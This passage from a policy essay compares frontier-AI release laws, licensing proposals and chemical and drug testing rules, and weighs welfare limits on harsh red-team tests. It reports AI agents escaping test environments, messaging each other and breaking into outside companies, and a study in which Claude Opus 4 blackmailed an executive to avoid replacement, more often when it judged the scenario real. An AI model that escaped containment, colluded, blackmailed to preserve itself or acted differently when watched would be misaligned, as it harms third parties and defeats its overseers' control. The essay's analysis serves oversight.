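The definition applies equally to a release to one customer and a release to a hundred million users. A developer that omitted a test and therefore released its model to only twenty hospitals would have the same reporting duties as one that omitted the test and released worldwide, so the state laws give developers no legal reason to limit a release's users, functions, scale or duration to match what testers have examined.

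The exception for evaluators is necessary, because otherwise nobody outside the company could test a model before its release. But it depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, which the developer is best placed to describe. A company could give thousands of businesses a preview, collect their comments and call the exercise an evaluation. Illinois widens the exception to cover research. The laws also count affiliates together when measuring revenue but do not specify whether an affiliate is a third party, so a parent company might be able to use its subsidiary's model throughout the group without "deploying" it.

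Under the EU's AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether or not anyone pays, so free services and downloads can count. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble, would also leave out models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

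### Internal use after the incidents of 2026

Leaving out internal use to keep regulators out of the laboratory looks less sensible now that AI models have broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

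Politicians soon cited these escapes as a reason for new laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, refers to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

A rule that applied only to release would have prevented none of these breaches, since they happened while the models were still being tested. The breaches also complicate the case for compulsory testing, because the tests themselves caused harm. A developer could cite that harm as a reason, besides welfare, to run fewer realistic tests. Better containment would address that concern while keeping the evidence from realistic tests, but it has drawbacks, and Long, Sebo and Sims would want to ask whether confinement wrongs the system.

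The state laws partly cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", a requirement that Mayer Brown (2025) also lists for California. Neither New York nor Illinois defines "extensively". Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another agreed schedule, so a swarm of agents can break into another company and withdraw long before the next one is due.

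The incident-reporting rules have a more surprising gap. In New York and Illinois, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, provided this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement, so any loss of control would count.

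Lawmakers could not forbid all internal use until every evaluation is complete, because testers have to use a model to test it. A workable condition would have stages. The developer could start with sealed testing, allow limited use by its staff after the first results, and give the model broad access to the company's systems only after the harder tests. The FRONTIER Act moves toward this by requiring large developers to review their assessments before deciding whether to use a model internally, but it leaves the decision to them.

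### Why open weights cannot be called back

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can quickly correct a fault, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. The developer does not know who has these copies and cannot update or delete them. A recall order could make it remove its download page, but the existing copies would keep working.

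People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often with modest effort. Long hostile sessions show whether the safeguards of a model on the developer's servers will withstand abuse. They show much less about skilled attackers who have open weights, because those attackers can remove the safeguards. Testers learn more about open models by measuring what they can do without their refusals. Under a welfare limit on sustained abuse, testers might therefore lose less evidence about misuse of an open model than of a closed one, although the refusals would still matter for ordinary users who run the model unchanged.

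Publication lets outsiders study a model without the developer's permission and run tests that the developer left out. But they would be looking for dangers after everyone had the model, including anyone who wanted to exploit it.

The timing of reports therefore matters. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act let a developer publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" release. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as a possible substantial modification, which could require a new report, but that report could appear at the same moment as the weights. If an official then found a serious gap in the report, it would be too late to stop the release. For open weights, a requirement can prevent a release only if the developer must meet it beforehand.

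### How the rules compare

None of the state laws fits the model of registration, approval or power to block. The closest is a filing requirement in New York and Illinois, where no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so the requirement differs from a "no data, no market" rule, which would demand safety data. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

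Earlier drafts were stricter. The legislature's original RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amending law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the whole text, and the negotiators meant to align it with California's law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's law, SB 53, also followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. After that veto, state bills more widely shifted from liability towards transparency, according to Carnegie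 Endowment (2025).

Even the original New York ban would have been an imperfect release condition. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the state would have had to show that a model posed such a risk, and a missing test would have made that harder.

Article 55 requires developers to test their models, and enforcement comes afterwards. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice adds something closer to registration. Signatories write a report on each model before putting it on the market and normally give it to the EU's AI Office by then, though the Code allows a short delay in some cases. They also promise not to proceed unless they judge the risks acceptable. The AI Office does not have to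 approve the report before release.

The main federal proposals would let the government block frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

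Senate negotiators are working on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the draft, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

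Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

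Anthropic's bill resembles the American chemicals law of 1976, under which officials had to seek an injunction if the company objected. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer then goes to a hearing or court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal would also require developers to test their models and share the findings with the public, a company spokesperson said in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The reported terms do not require developers to complete those tests before release.

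| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Main duty linked to release | Closest kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Duty to test, with a power to block |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Report on the model and judge its risks acceptable | Registration, for signatories |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a report by the day of release | Disclosure |
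| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same, and file an identity statement | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Same as New York | Disclosure with audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Publish a report by the day of release | Power to block |
| Senate draft | No published text | Still under negotiation | Power to block |
| Anthropic's bill | Draft shown to lawmakers | Test the model and share the findings | Power to block, through a court |

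The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. The act would displace the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name the three state laws as targets. Anthropic's bill would also override certain state laws.

Under each of the federal proposals, officials could act against a model only after finding that it posed an imminent danger or, in the Senate draft, that it was unsafe. The clearest evidence would usually be a bad evaluation result, so a developer would have reason to skip the hostile test sessions, as under the 1976 chemicals law. Outside assessors might notice the omission, but it would not by itself establish an imminent risk.

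### Whether any rule in force forbids an untested release

No American statute in force makes the release of a frontier model depend on a completed evaluation, and the New York and Illinois laws will not do so when they take effect. A developer in California must report on the assessments it ran under its own framework, so a developer that runs fewer has less to report.

Article 55 comes closer to a release condition, because a developer that releases a covered model without evaluating it breaks EU law. The Act's recitals also call for evaluation, particularly before the first release. But the article does not forbid the release, and the Commission would have to discover the omission and act on it. The Act does set a true release condition for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell these systems.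 The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, and the first now apply from December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

China has a stricter rule for public chatbots. Since 2023 it has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Companies generally wait for clearance before launching. The required tests concentrate on illegal and politically unacceptable content, so a system could pass them without anyone checking whether it would help build a weapon.

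None of the American or European rules mentions AI welfare, nor do the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act or the press accounts of Anthropic's bill. The closest phrase is "non-human welfare", which the Code of Practice includes among examples of risks that signatories might consider. It refers to a model's effects on others, not to how testers treat the model.

The laws do not mention AI welfare, so a developer cannot claim a welfare exemption. Under the American laws it does not need one, because a developer that drops a test to protect its model can leave the test out of its framework. It does not have to file a form, and its reason for dropping the test does not expire. New York lets developers withhold details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe why they did so.

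### The case for and against licensing

Licensing would go furthest towards closing this gap, because a developer could not release a frontier model, or in some versions even train one, until an authority had approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency to the U.S. Senate in May 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues included licences among the options for regulators. Lawmakers have since moved away from licensing, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves.

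Supporters of licensing argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who know far more about their models than officials do. A licence would make developers share that knowledge before the public bore the risk. Like American drug regulators, the authority could refuse a licence because the evidence was too thin, without having to prove danger. The argument is stronger for open weights, because a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken delay can usually be reversed.

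Opponents doubt that an authority could judge the evidence. Drug regulators can rely on adequate and well-controlled trials, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to elicit capabilities and how to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested. An authority that approved models based on poor evaluations might give the public false confidence. It would also have to compete for scarce experts with the companies it reviews.

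Delay is also a serious drawback. The 1962 drug law gave officials 180 days to act on an application, and an AI developer may replace its model within that time. Large companies can afford long reviews more easily than new competitors, so licensing could protect the firms it was meant to restrain. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors stress that the bill spares smaller innovators, and they say it would protect the public without slowing American innovation. A licence that applied only to models above a computing threshold could also miss smaller models with dangerous abilities, a criticism California's governor made when he vetoed SB 1047.

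Opponents also worry that a government could use licences to punish companies it dislikes. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that Washington forced the company in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CNA does not give the legal basis for the suspension. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal body able to suspend a model, and it would need a judge's order. The FRONTIER Act would also limit action on imminent catastrophic risk to a single procedure. These limits guard against abuse, but they make it harder to stop a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

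The disagreement depends largely on how well evaluations can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If good tests can do this, an authority can learn to interpret the results, and the delay may be worthwhile. Otherwise, licensing adds delay and offers little protection. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by licensing the outside organisations that assess developers, but not the models themselves.

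A registration rule for frontier models would require less of officials than a licensing rule. They would only check that the developer had run each required evaluation on the version it planned to release. This would take little time and avoid much of the argument about officials' competence. But developers could still meet the rule with token tests unless it also specified how hard testers must try, and a welfare limit would restrict that effort.

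## Limiting a test method without excusing the missing evidence

A welfare limit can restrict how testers gather evidence while a release condition still requires the evidence. If a rule forbids a developer to threaten a model with shutdown for three hundred messages in a row, the developer must find another way to learn how the model behaves under sustained threat. Until then, the developer cannot release the model as though it had passed. European chemicals law already combines both kinds of rule.

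### Animal tests as a last resort

Article 13 of the European Union's REACH regulation requires companies to study a substance's toxicity to people without using vertebrate animals "whenever possible". Article 25 (*Objectives and general rules*, 2015) permits vertebrate tests "only as a last resort". Neither article reduces the data a company must submit, which depends on how much of the substance it makes.

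The easiest way to spare animals is not to repeat tests. Before registering a substance, a company must ask ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, whether anyone has registered it, and must state which of the missing data would require new vertebrate tests. It must wait for the answer before starting those tests, according to HSA's *Duty to inquire*, a guide from the Irish regulator. If another company submitted a vertebrate study within the past twelve years, the new company must ask for it and may not repeat it. After twelve years, it can use the study summaries freely.

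The two companies must then agree on a fair share of the cost. If they fail, the newcomer tells ECHA, which within a month gives it permission to cite the study if it can prove that it has paid a share. A dispute over cost is therefore no reason to test more animals, and the owner of the data cannot use them to keep a competitor off the market.

REACH did let companies register without the evidence in one situation. Until June 2018, companies that made the same older substance pooled their data in a forum. If the owner of a vertebrate study refused to share it, the others registered without it and explained the gap in their dossiers. ECHA could order a repeat of the study only if the owner still had not shared it a year later. In the meantime, the owner faced a penalty for withholding the study and could not register the substance itself. So the gap was temporary, and the missing study already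 existed.

A company needs ECHA's permission to run the most demanding studies, which tend to use the most animals, and must submit a proposal under Article 40. If the test involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes the name of the substance and the hazard, and anyone has 45 days to submit scientifically valid information that might make the test unnecessary. ECHA can then order the test, change its conditions, require additional tests or reject the proposal. Taylor (2014) counted 817 proposals for vertebrate tests, on 480 substances, between 2009 and 2012. Since September 2015, companies have also had to explain how they considered alternatives. ECHA introduced this requirement after a decision by the EU Ombudsman, according to the law firm Krogerus (2015).

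A drawback of this review is that ECHA has 180 days to draft its decision on a proposal for a new substance, and the company may already be selling the substance during that time. Reviewing harsh AI tests in advance would be reasonable too, but a developer that could release its model during the review would benefit from a slow reviewer. Both the review and the tests that follow it would have to be finished before release.

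### When other evidence can replace a test

Annex XI of REACH lists the general grounds on which a company may depart from the standard tests. The company can use older studies that followed a different method, computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure, tests on cells, or results from similar substances. It can also combine several weaker sources. It may omit some tests if people will hardly be exposed to the substance, or if the substance makes the test technically impossible, for instance because it might explode on contact with water. Animal suffering is not on the list, which reachonline.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces in an older wording.

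Read-across means using test results from similar substances to predict a substance's effects. For example, if laboratories have tested two close chemical relatives of a new solvent for harm to fertility, a company can predict the solvent's result, provided all three share a structure that explains their effects. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which has applied since January 2022, sets out what the company must show. The earlier studies must cover the key measurements of the missing test and, where duration matters, must have exposed the animals for at least as long. The company must also summarise each study, explain why the prediction should hold, and support the explanation with evidence.

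A company that combines several sources of evidence must show that they are independent and that together they answer the question the missing study would have answered. Once it has shown this, it has met the requirement, and REACH forbids further vertebrate tests on that point.

Annex XI requires stronger evidence to show that a substance is safe than to show that it is dangerous. If a test on cells suggests that a substance is dangerous, the result can count as evidence. If the test finds no danger, the company normally still has to run the standard test, unless a validation study has established that the cell method is reliable. The rules on study length are similar. A 28-day study that finds severe toxicity can make a 90-day study unnecessary, but a company cannot use a safe dose from a 28-day study to argue that exposure is too low for the longer study to matter.

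The Commission also closed two loopholes that an AI rule might reopen. Companies can rely on studies that used non-standard methods only if the data were generated before 1 June 2008, so a company cannot run a weak study now and cite it next year as existing data. If a test method does not specify the dose, the company must test at "appropriately high dose levels" or justify a lower dose based on the substance's properties or biological effects. Animal tests are a last resort under REACH, but a company that runs one cannot make it too mild to find anything.

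Cefic, the European chemical industry's lobby, complains in its *REACH Action Plan* (2025) that ECHA often rejects substitutes for animal tests, forcing companies to run them. Three campaign groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust (2025), blame poor substitutes for many of the registrations that break the rules.

### When another law forbids the test

The German company Symrise makes an ultraviolet filter used only in cosmetics. The EU bans animal testing for cosmetics. In 2018, however, ECHA ordered Symrise to supply four studies for its REACH registration, including two on rats or rabbits and one on fish. Symrise had offered substitutes for three of the four, and ECHA had rejected them. The company argued that it could not be required to supply data that another law stopped it from gathering.

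The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, disagreed in *Symrise v ECHA* (2023). It read the cosmetics ban as covering only tests that a company uses to prove a cosmetic safe for its users. Factory workers who handle the ingredient face different risks, which the cosmetics law does not address, so the REACH requirement still applied. Unilever, which supported Symrise, said the order would prevent companies from keeping their promises to end animal testing. The court answered that Symrise could still avoid the tests by producing valid substitutes.

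Cruelty Free Europe called the cosmetics ban virtually meaningless after the ruling, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023). ECHA replied that companies need animal tests only when nothing else can demonstrate safe use. The campaigners have a point, because a ban that stops applying whenever another law requires data protects fewer animals than its wording suggests. But if the court had agreed with Symrise, workers would have had to handle a chemical without adequate studies of its effects on fertility and unborn children.

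If a legislature banned some hostile tests of AI systems, a developer could make Symrise's argument. Symrise lost because the two laws concerned different people, but two AI laws might concern the same people. The legislature would be wise to say in the ban that the need for evidence remains.

### Drugs that nobody can ethically test on people

The problem is harder in American drug law, because the people who would suffer in the test are the ones the product is for. A company cannot poison volunteers with nerve gas to see whether its antidote works. Since 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve such products based on animal studies, under regulations usually called the Animal Rule.

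The rule applies only to products that prevent or treat serious harm from lethal or permanently disabling substances, whether chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Trials on people must be unethical, and it must also have been impossible to study the product after an accident or attack. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart I*, a company cannot use the rule if it could win approval by an ordinary route. Well-controlled animal studies must then show that the product is "reasonably likely" to benefit people, and FDA relies on them only if they meet four conditions:

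1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The effect appears in more than one species likely to respond as people would, or in a single species that is a well-established model for people.
3. The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of severe illness.
4. Data on how the product behaves in animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

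The rule relaxes only the requirement to prove that the product works. FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals* explains that the ordinary safety requirements still apply, because a company can usually test the medicine's safety in healthy volunteers without exposing them to the poison.

FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists three obligations that approval leaves with the company. The company must study the product in people once that becomes feasible and ethical, and must submit a plan for doing so with its application. It must follow any restrictions FDA places on how the product reaches patients if safe use requires them. It must also give patients information explaining that, for ethical or practical reasons, approval was based on efficacy studies in animals alone.

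Pyridostigmine was the first drug approved under the rule, in February 2003, according to Pink Sheet's *Nerve Gas Agent Pyridostigmine Is First Approval Under Animal Efficacy Rule* (2003). Soldiers take it before a possible attack with soman, a nerve agent that permanently disables an enzyme the body needs to control its muscles. Pyridostigmine temporarily binds to some of that enzyme, which protects it from soman. In studies on monkeys and guinea pigs, more animals survived soman if they had received the drug beforehand and antidotes afterwards. Doctors were already familiar with the drug's safety in people because they had prescribed larger doses for a muscle disease since the 1950s.

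Tecovirimat, a smallpox drug sold as TPOXX, followed in July 2018, according to an FDA list. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, so there were no patients to treat. The company infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus, both close relatives of smallpox, and far more treated animals survived than untreated ones. The company also checked the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

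Researchers later tested tecovirimat on people with mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus. In 2024, a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo found that the drug did not heal patients' sores any faster than a placebo. This does not prove that it would fail against smallpox, because the animal studies had measured survival after a usually fatal dose of virus, and many of the trial's patients had been ill for days before treatment. Still, the result is a good reason to keep collecting evidence after a substitute has been accepted.

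### Children, and the move away from animal tests

Since the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, companies seeking US approval for many kinds of new drug have had to study them in children. FDA can waive the requirement if the studies are impossible or highly impracticable, for instance because too few children have the disease. It can also grant a waiver if strong evidence suggests that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe in children, or if the drug offers them no meaningful benefit over existing treatments and few of them are likely to take it. If FDA grants a waiver because the drug would be ineffective or unsafe, the label must include that information. Waivers on other grounds carry no such requirement, so doctors may learn only that nobody has established the drug's effects in children.

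FDA can also use evidence from adults to conclude that a drug works in children if the disease and the drug's effects are sufficiently similar in both groups. Companies usually have to add some data from children, such as how quickly their bodies clear the drug. This is close to read-across and has the same weakness, because someone has to establish the similarity first.

Congress loosened the rules on animal tests in December 2022 with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0. The law on human trials had referred to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". Congress replaced this with "nonclinical tests", a term that covers cell tests, computer models, devices that imitate human organs, and animal tests. The law no longer singles out animal tests, but companies must still give FDA enough evidence of safety before they give a new drug to volunteers.

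In April 2025, FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to a single target in the body. Animal tests often predict poorly how these drugs will affect people. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. FDA's case for the change therefore rests on better evidence as well as animal welfare. Regulators do not have to choose between welfare and safety when both favour the same method, but with AI systems they may often have to.

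### Replacing, reducing and refining a harsh AI test

In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three ways to make animal experiments more humane, now known as the 3Rs. Replacement means using a method that needs no animals, reduction means using fewer of them, and refinement means causing each of them less suffering. *Further considerations for meeting the standard information requirements*, guidance from the British regulator HSE, says that a company with a choice of tests should use the least severe.

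Testing a model with threats of shutdown is a good example of where the 3Rs could apply to AI. In a short test of this kind that Anthropic published in June 2025, 16 models from several developers had access to email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, which no exam would have shown.

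The threat in that experiment took up only a few emails. A harsher version might give the model ordinary office work over 300 messages and repeatedly remind it that it will be shut down that evening, while leaving it ways to copy itself or mislead its operators. Testers would want to know whether a model that behaves well after ten threats still does after a hundred. If a welfare limit capped such runs at 50 messages, the developer could use several substitutes.

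Testers may already have transcripts of hundreds of long runs on a previous version of the model. Rereading them doesn't expose a model to more threats and may reveal early signs of trouble that the first readers missed, but it can't show what training has since changed. Testers could also give the new model an old transcript that stops at message 299 and ask it for the next reply. This would show how it responds late in a long run without generating the whole run. But the earlier replies would come from another model, and the new one might never have let the conversation go that way. It is also unclear how much this spares the new model, since it still has to process all the threats once.

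Old transcripts also need a cut-off like the one in REACH. Otherwise a developer could run a few weak tests shortly before the limit on testing took effect and cite them for years.

**Evidence from a sibling model.** Developers often release several models of different sizes, trained in similar ways on similar data. Testers could run the full 300 messages on a small one and apply the result to its larger sibling, as read-across does for chemicals. If the small model starts to sabotage its work at message 120, the developer has reason to expect the same fault in the large one. Good behavior from the small model is weaker evidence, because larger models can plan better and may find ways to resist that smaller ones do not.

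Chemists can point to a structure that explains why two substances act alike. Nobody can yet do this reliably for AI models, whose behaviour depends on details of training that their developers do not fully understand. One could ask for results from several siblings, much as the Animal Rule normally requires results from more than one species. But testing a sibling spares the larger model by exposing another model to the same test. This makes sense if the sibling is less likely to have interests, but a model too simple to have interests may also be too simple to show how the larger one would react to a threat. Animal researchers face the same difficulty, since the animals most like people are usually the most informative and the hardest to justify using.

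**Analysis of internal activations.** A model produces patterns of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns that accompany deception or an intention to break rules. Testers could then look for warning signs in a short run, before the model misbehaves. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that probes predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But they had trained those models to misbehave on a particular cue, and a fault that arises by accident may produce different activations.

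A probe can read only what the model is processing at the time, so if sustained threats change a model's behaviour at message 200, a probe at message 50 may find no sign that this will happen. Probing may also raise the privacy concerns that Long, Sebo and Sims describe, in which case the developer would be replacing one contested method with another.

**Shorter runs and stopping rules.** Testers could run the threats for 50 messages, as many times as they liked. How much these runs show depends on how safeguards fail. Suppose first that a model has the same small chance *h* of giving way at every message. Its chance of giving way at some point in *n* messages is then 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If testers complete 60 runs of 50 messages without a failure, they have seen 3,000 safe messages, and by a standard rule of thumb they can be 95% confident that *h* is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. The failure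 rate over 300 messages could still be as high as about 26%. If they had completed 60 full runs of 300 messages without a failure, they could have put that rate below about 5% with the same confidence.

The short runs also assume that the chance of failure doesn't rise as the conversation goes on, which is what the long test checks. If threats wear a model down, that chance rises, and a model that is safe for 80 messages and then collapses would pass all 60 short runs. For the same reason, REACH does not accept a clean 28-day study in place of a 90-day one.

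Testers lose less evidence with stopping rules. If a model starts sabotaging its work at message 40, they can end the run, because they already have their answer. They can also end the whole series early. If three of the first five runs end in sabotage, another fifty would add little except a more exact figure. Both rules lose little evidence, and both could spare the model most of the threats in the cases where it is doing worst.

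Stopping a test because the model seems distressed is more dangerous. Distress and failure may go together, so a tester who halts every distressed run could remove most of the runs that were about to fail and make the model look safer than it is. The developer should therefore report these runs as unfinished and supply other evidence about what would have happened next. The same applies when the model ends the conversation itself, unless the released version can also do that. If it can, ending the conversation is a valid test result, although a determined user can open a new one.

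| Substitute | Who still receives threats | If it finds a problem | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old transcripts | Nobody, unless testers replay them | The new model may have the same fault | Training may have introduced a new fault |
| Sibling model | The sibling | Good reason to suspect the larger model | Weak evidence, especially if the sibling is much smaller |
| Activations | The model, for a shorter time | A warning to investigate | Little evidence about later messages |
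| Shorter runs | The model, for a shorter time | Enough to fail the model | Evidence only for runs of that length |

Combining the substitutes would help if their weaknesses differed. A sibling that behaves well for 300 messages and a large model that shows no warning signs for 50 are more reassuring together than either is alone. But the two results are less independent than they look if the same team wrote the threats, trained the probe and decided what counted as sabotage, because one mistaken idea about how models misbehave could undermine both.

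### Whether the substitutes are good enough

The obvious objection is that toxicology has spent decades checking its substitutes for animal tests and AI testing has barely begun. Toxicology's substitutes have succeeded for some purposes. The European Animal Research Association reports the European Chemicals Agency's finding that 90% of new skin and eye irritation studies between 2019 and 2022 used no animals. But animal use rose in some studies of long-term health effects. A presentation published by EFSA (2025), the EU's food safety authority, notes that regulators accept no cell test or computer model as a full replacement for animals in the more demanding studies, such as those of repeated doses. The legal study *Towards non-animal testing in European regulatory toxicology* blames slow and restrictive validation, reluctant regulators and contradictory legislation for holding back non-animal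 methods.

Toxicologists have good substitute tests for quick, local effects and poor ones for harm that builds up over time. A run of 300 threats belongs in the second group. AI researchers have had far less time, so they shouldn't be expected to have solved this harder problem already.

A substitute for a red-team test also has to meet a higher standard than a substitute for an animal test. A rat is already an imperfect stand-in for a person, so a toxicologist who replaces rats with human cells may even end up with a better guide. Red teams test the model that people will actually use, so when they switch to a sibling or a probe, they give up direct evidence for indirect evidence. FDA was persuaded to move away from animal tests because they were a poor guide, and that argument mostly does not apply to red-teaming. It may apply in some cases, since models sometimes recognise a harsh test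 and behave differently. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

AI substitutes, however, should be much quicker to check. Developers can rerun an exact copy of a model as often as they like, whereas nobody can expose the same rat to a chemical twice from the same starting point. Developers also have records of long hostile runs on many earlier models, so they could apply each substitute to those models and see how often it would have predicted the result of the full test. A probe that had caught nineteen of twenty known failures would deserve some trust, but one that had caught only eleven would not. Because a substitute can work on five generations of models and fail on the sixth, developers would need to keep updating its record.

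Until a substitute has such a record, regulators could apply the rule used for cell tests, under which a worrying result would count at once but a reassuring one would leave the evidence incomplete. Under this strict rule, a welfare limit on testing with long threats might delay or narrow some releases for the first few years. The Animal Rule is more lenient, but it applies to treatments for nerve gas and smallpox, where people might die without an approved drug, and few AI products are needed that urgently.

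Strictness also means that some models must undergo the treatment the limit was meant to prevent. To check a substitute test on a new generation of models, testers need some full-length runs on that generation, including the threats. Tagliabue and Dung made a similar tradeoff when they sent insulting letters to a few models in the hope of sparing many later ones. Banning full runs would protect today's models, but it would also prevent testers from finding out which gentler tests they can trust.

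## The argument that a limit on testing should limit release

Gentler tests will not always give developers and regulators evidence they can trust, so some welfare limits will leave a gap. The argument that this gap should limit release has four steps:

1. A developer or regulator may sometimes be right to limit a safety test because it might harm the system.
2. Unless other evidence fills the gap, the limit leaves a risk to the public unmeasured.
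3. The public should not bear an unmeasured risk for the developer's gain.
4. So the developer should release the system only as far as its evidence reaches.

Someone could deny any of the first three claims. The conclusion also needs its own support, because the law has other ways to deal with risk.

### Whether a welfare limit can be right

The argument starts from the modest claim that welfare concerns can justify limiting a safety test. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a brain emulation whose maker satisfies a red-teaming rule by repeatedly tricking her into thinking she has escaped. Few people who pictured this would object to limiting the test.

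The case for limiting tests is far weaker for current language models, and Xiao and colleagues would reject any welfare-based limit on testing them. But the argument for limiting release holds even if they are right, because a developer that limits a test for a bad reason leaves the same gap in testing as one with a good reason, and has a weaker excuse for it. Someone who thinks AI welfare is nonsense can therefore still support the release rule.

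The rule also avoids the problem of measuring welfare, because an official checks whether the developer has the required evidence about danger to people and doesn't have to decide whether the model suffers. Xiao and colleagues, who distrust all current welfare measures, want regulators to prohibit the use of welfare scorecards as a condition of release.

This would still not address their warning that welfare language lets organisations present discretionary choices about liability, publicity and risk as morally necessary. A company that held back a model because it feared lawsuits could still claim to be protecting the model. The public would not get an honest explanation, but the untested system would stay off the market.

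### What testers miss when they cannot be harsh

Even a thoroughly tested model carries unmeasured risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), red-teaming is good at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them, and systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones. The argument therefore needs the narrower claim that the missing test would have found dangers the remaining tests will miss.

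Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (October 2026), which argues that a model's functional welfare affects how safely it behaves, so safety researchers should study it whatever philosophers decide about moral status. The paper uses "functional welfare" for the ways a model behaves as if things were going well or badly for it, depending on how well it represents itself as doing at its goals. It takes no position on whether the model feels anything.

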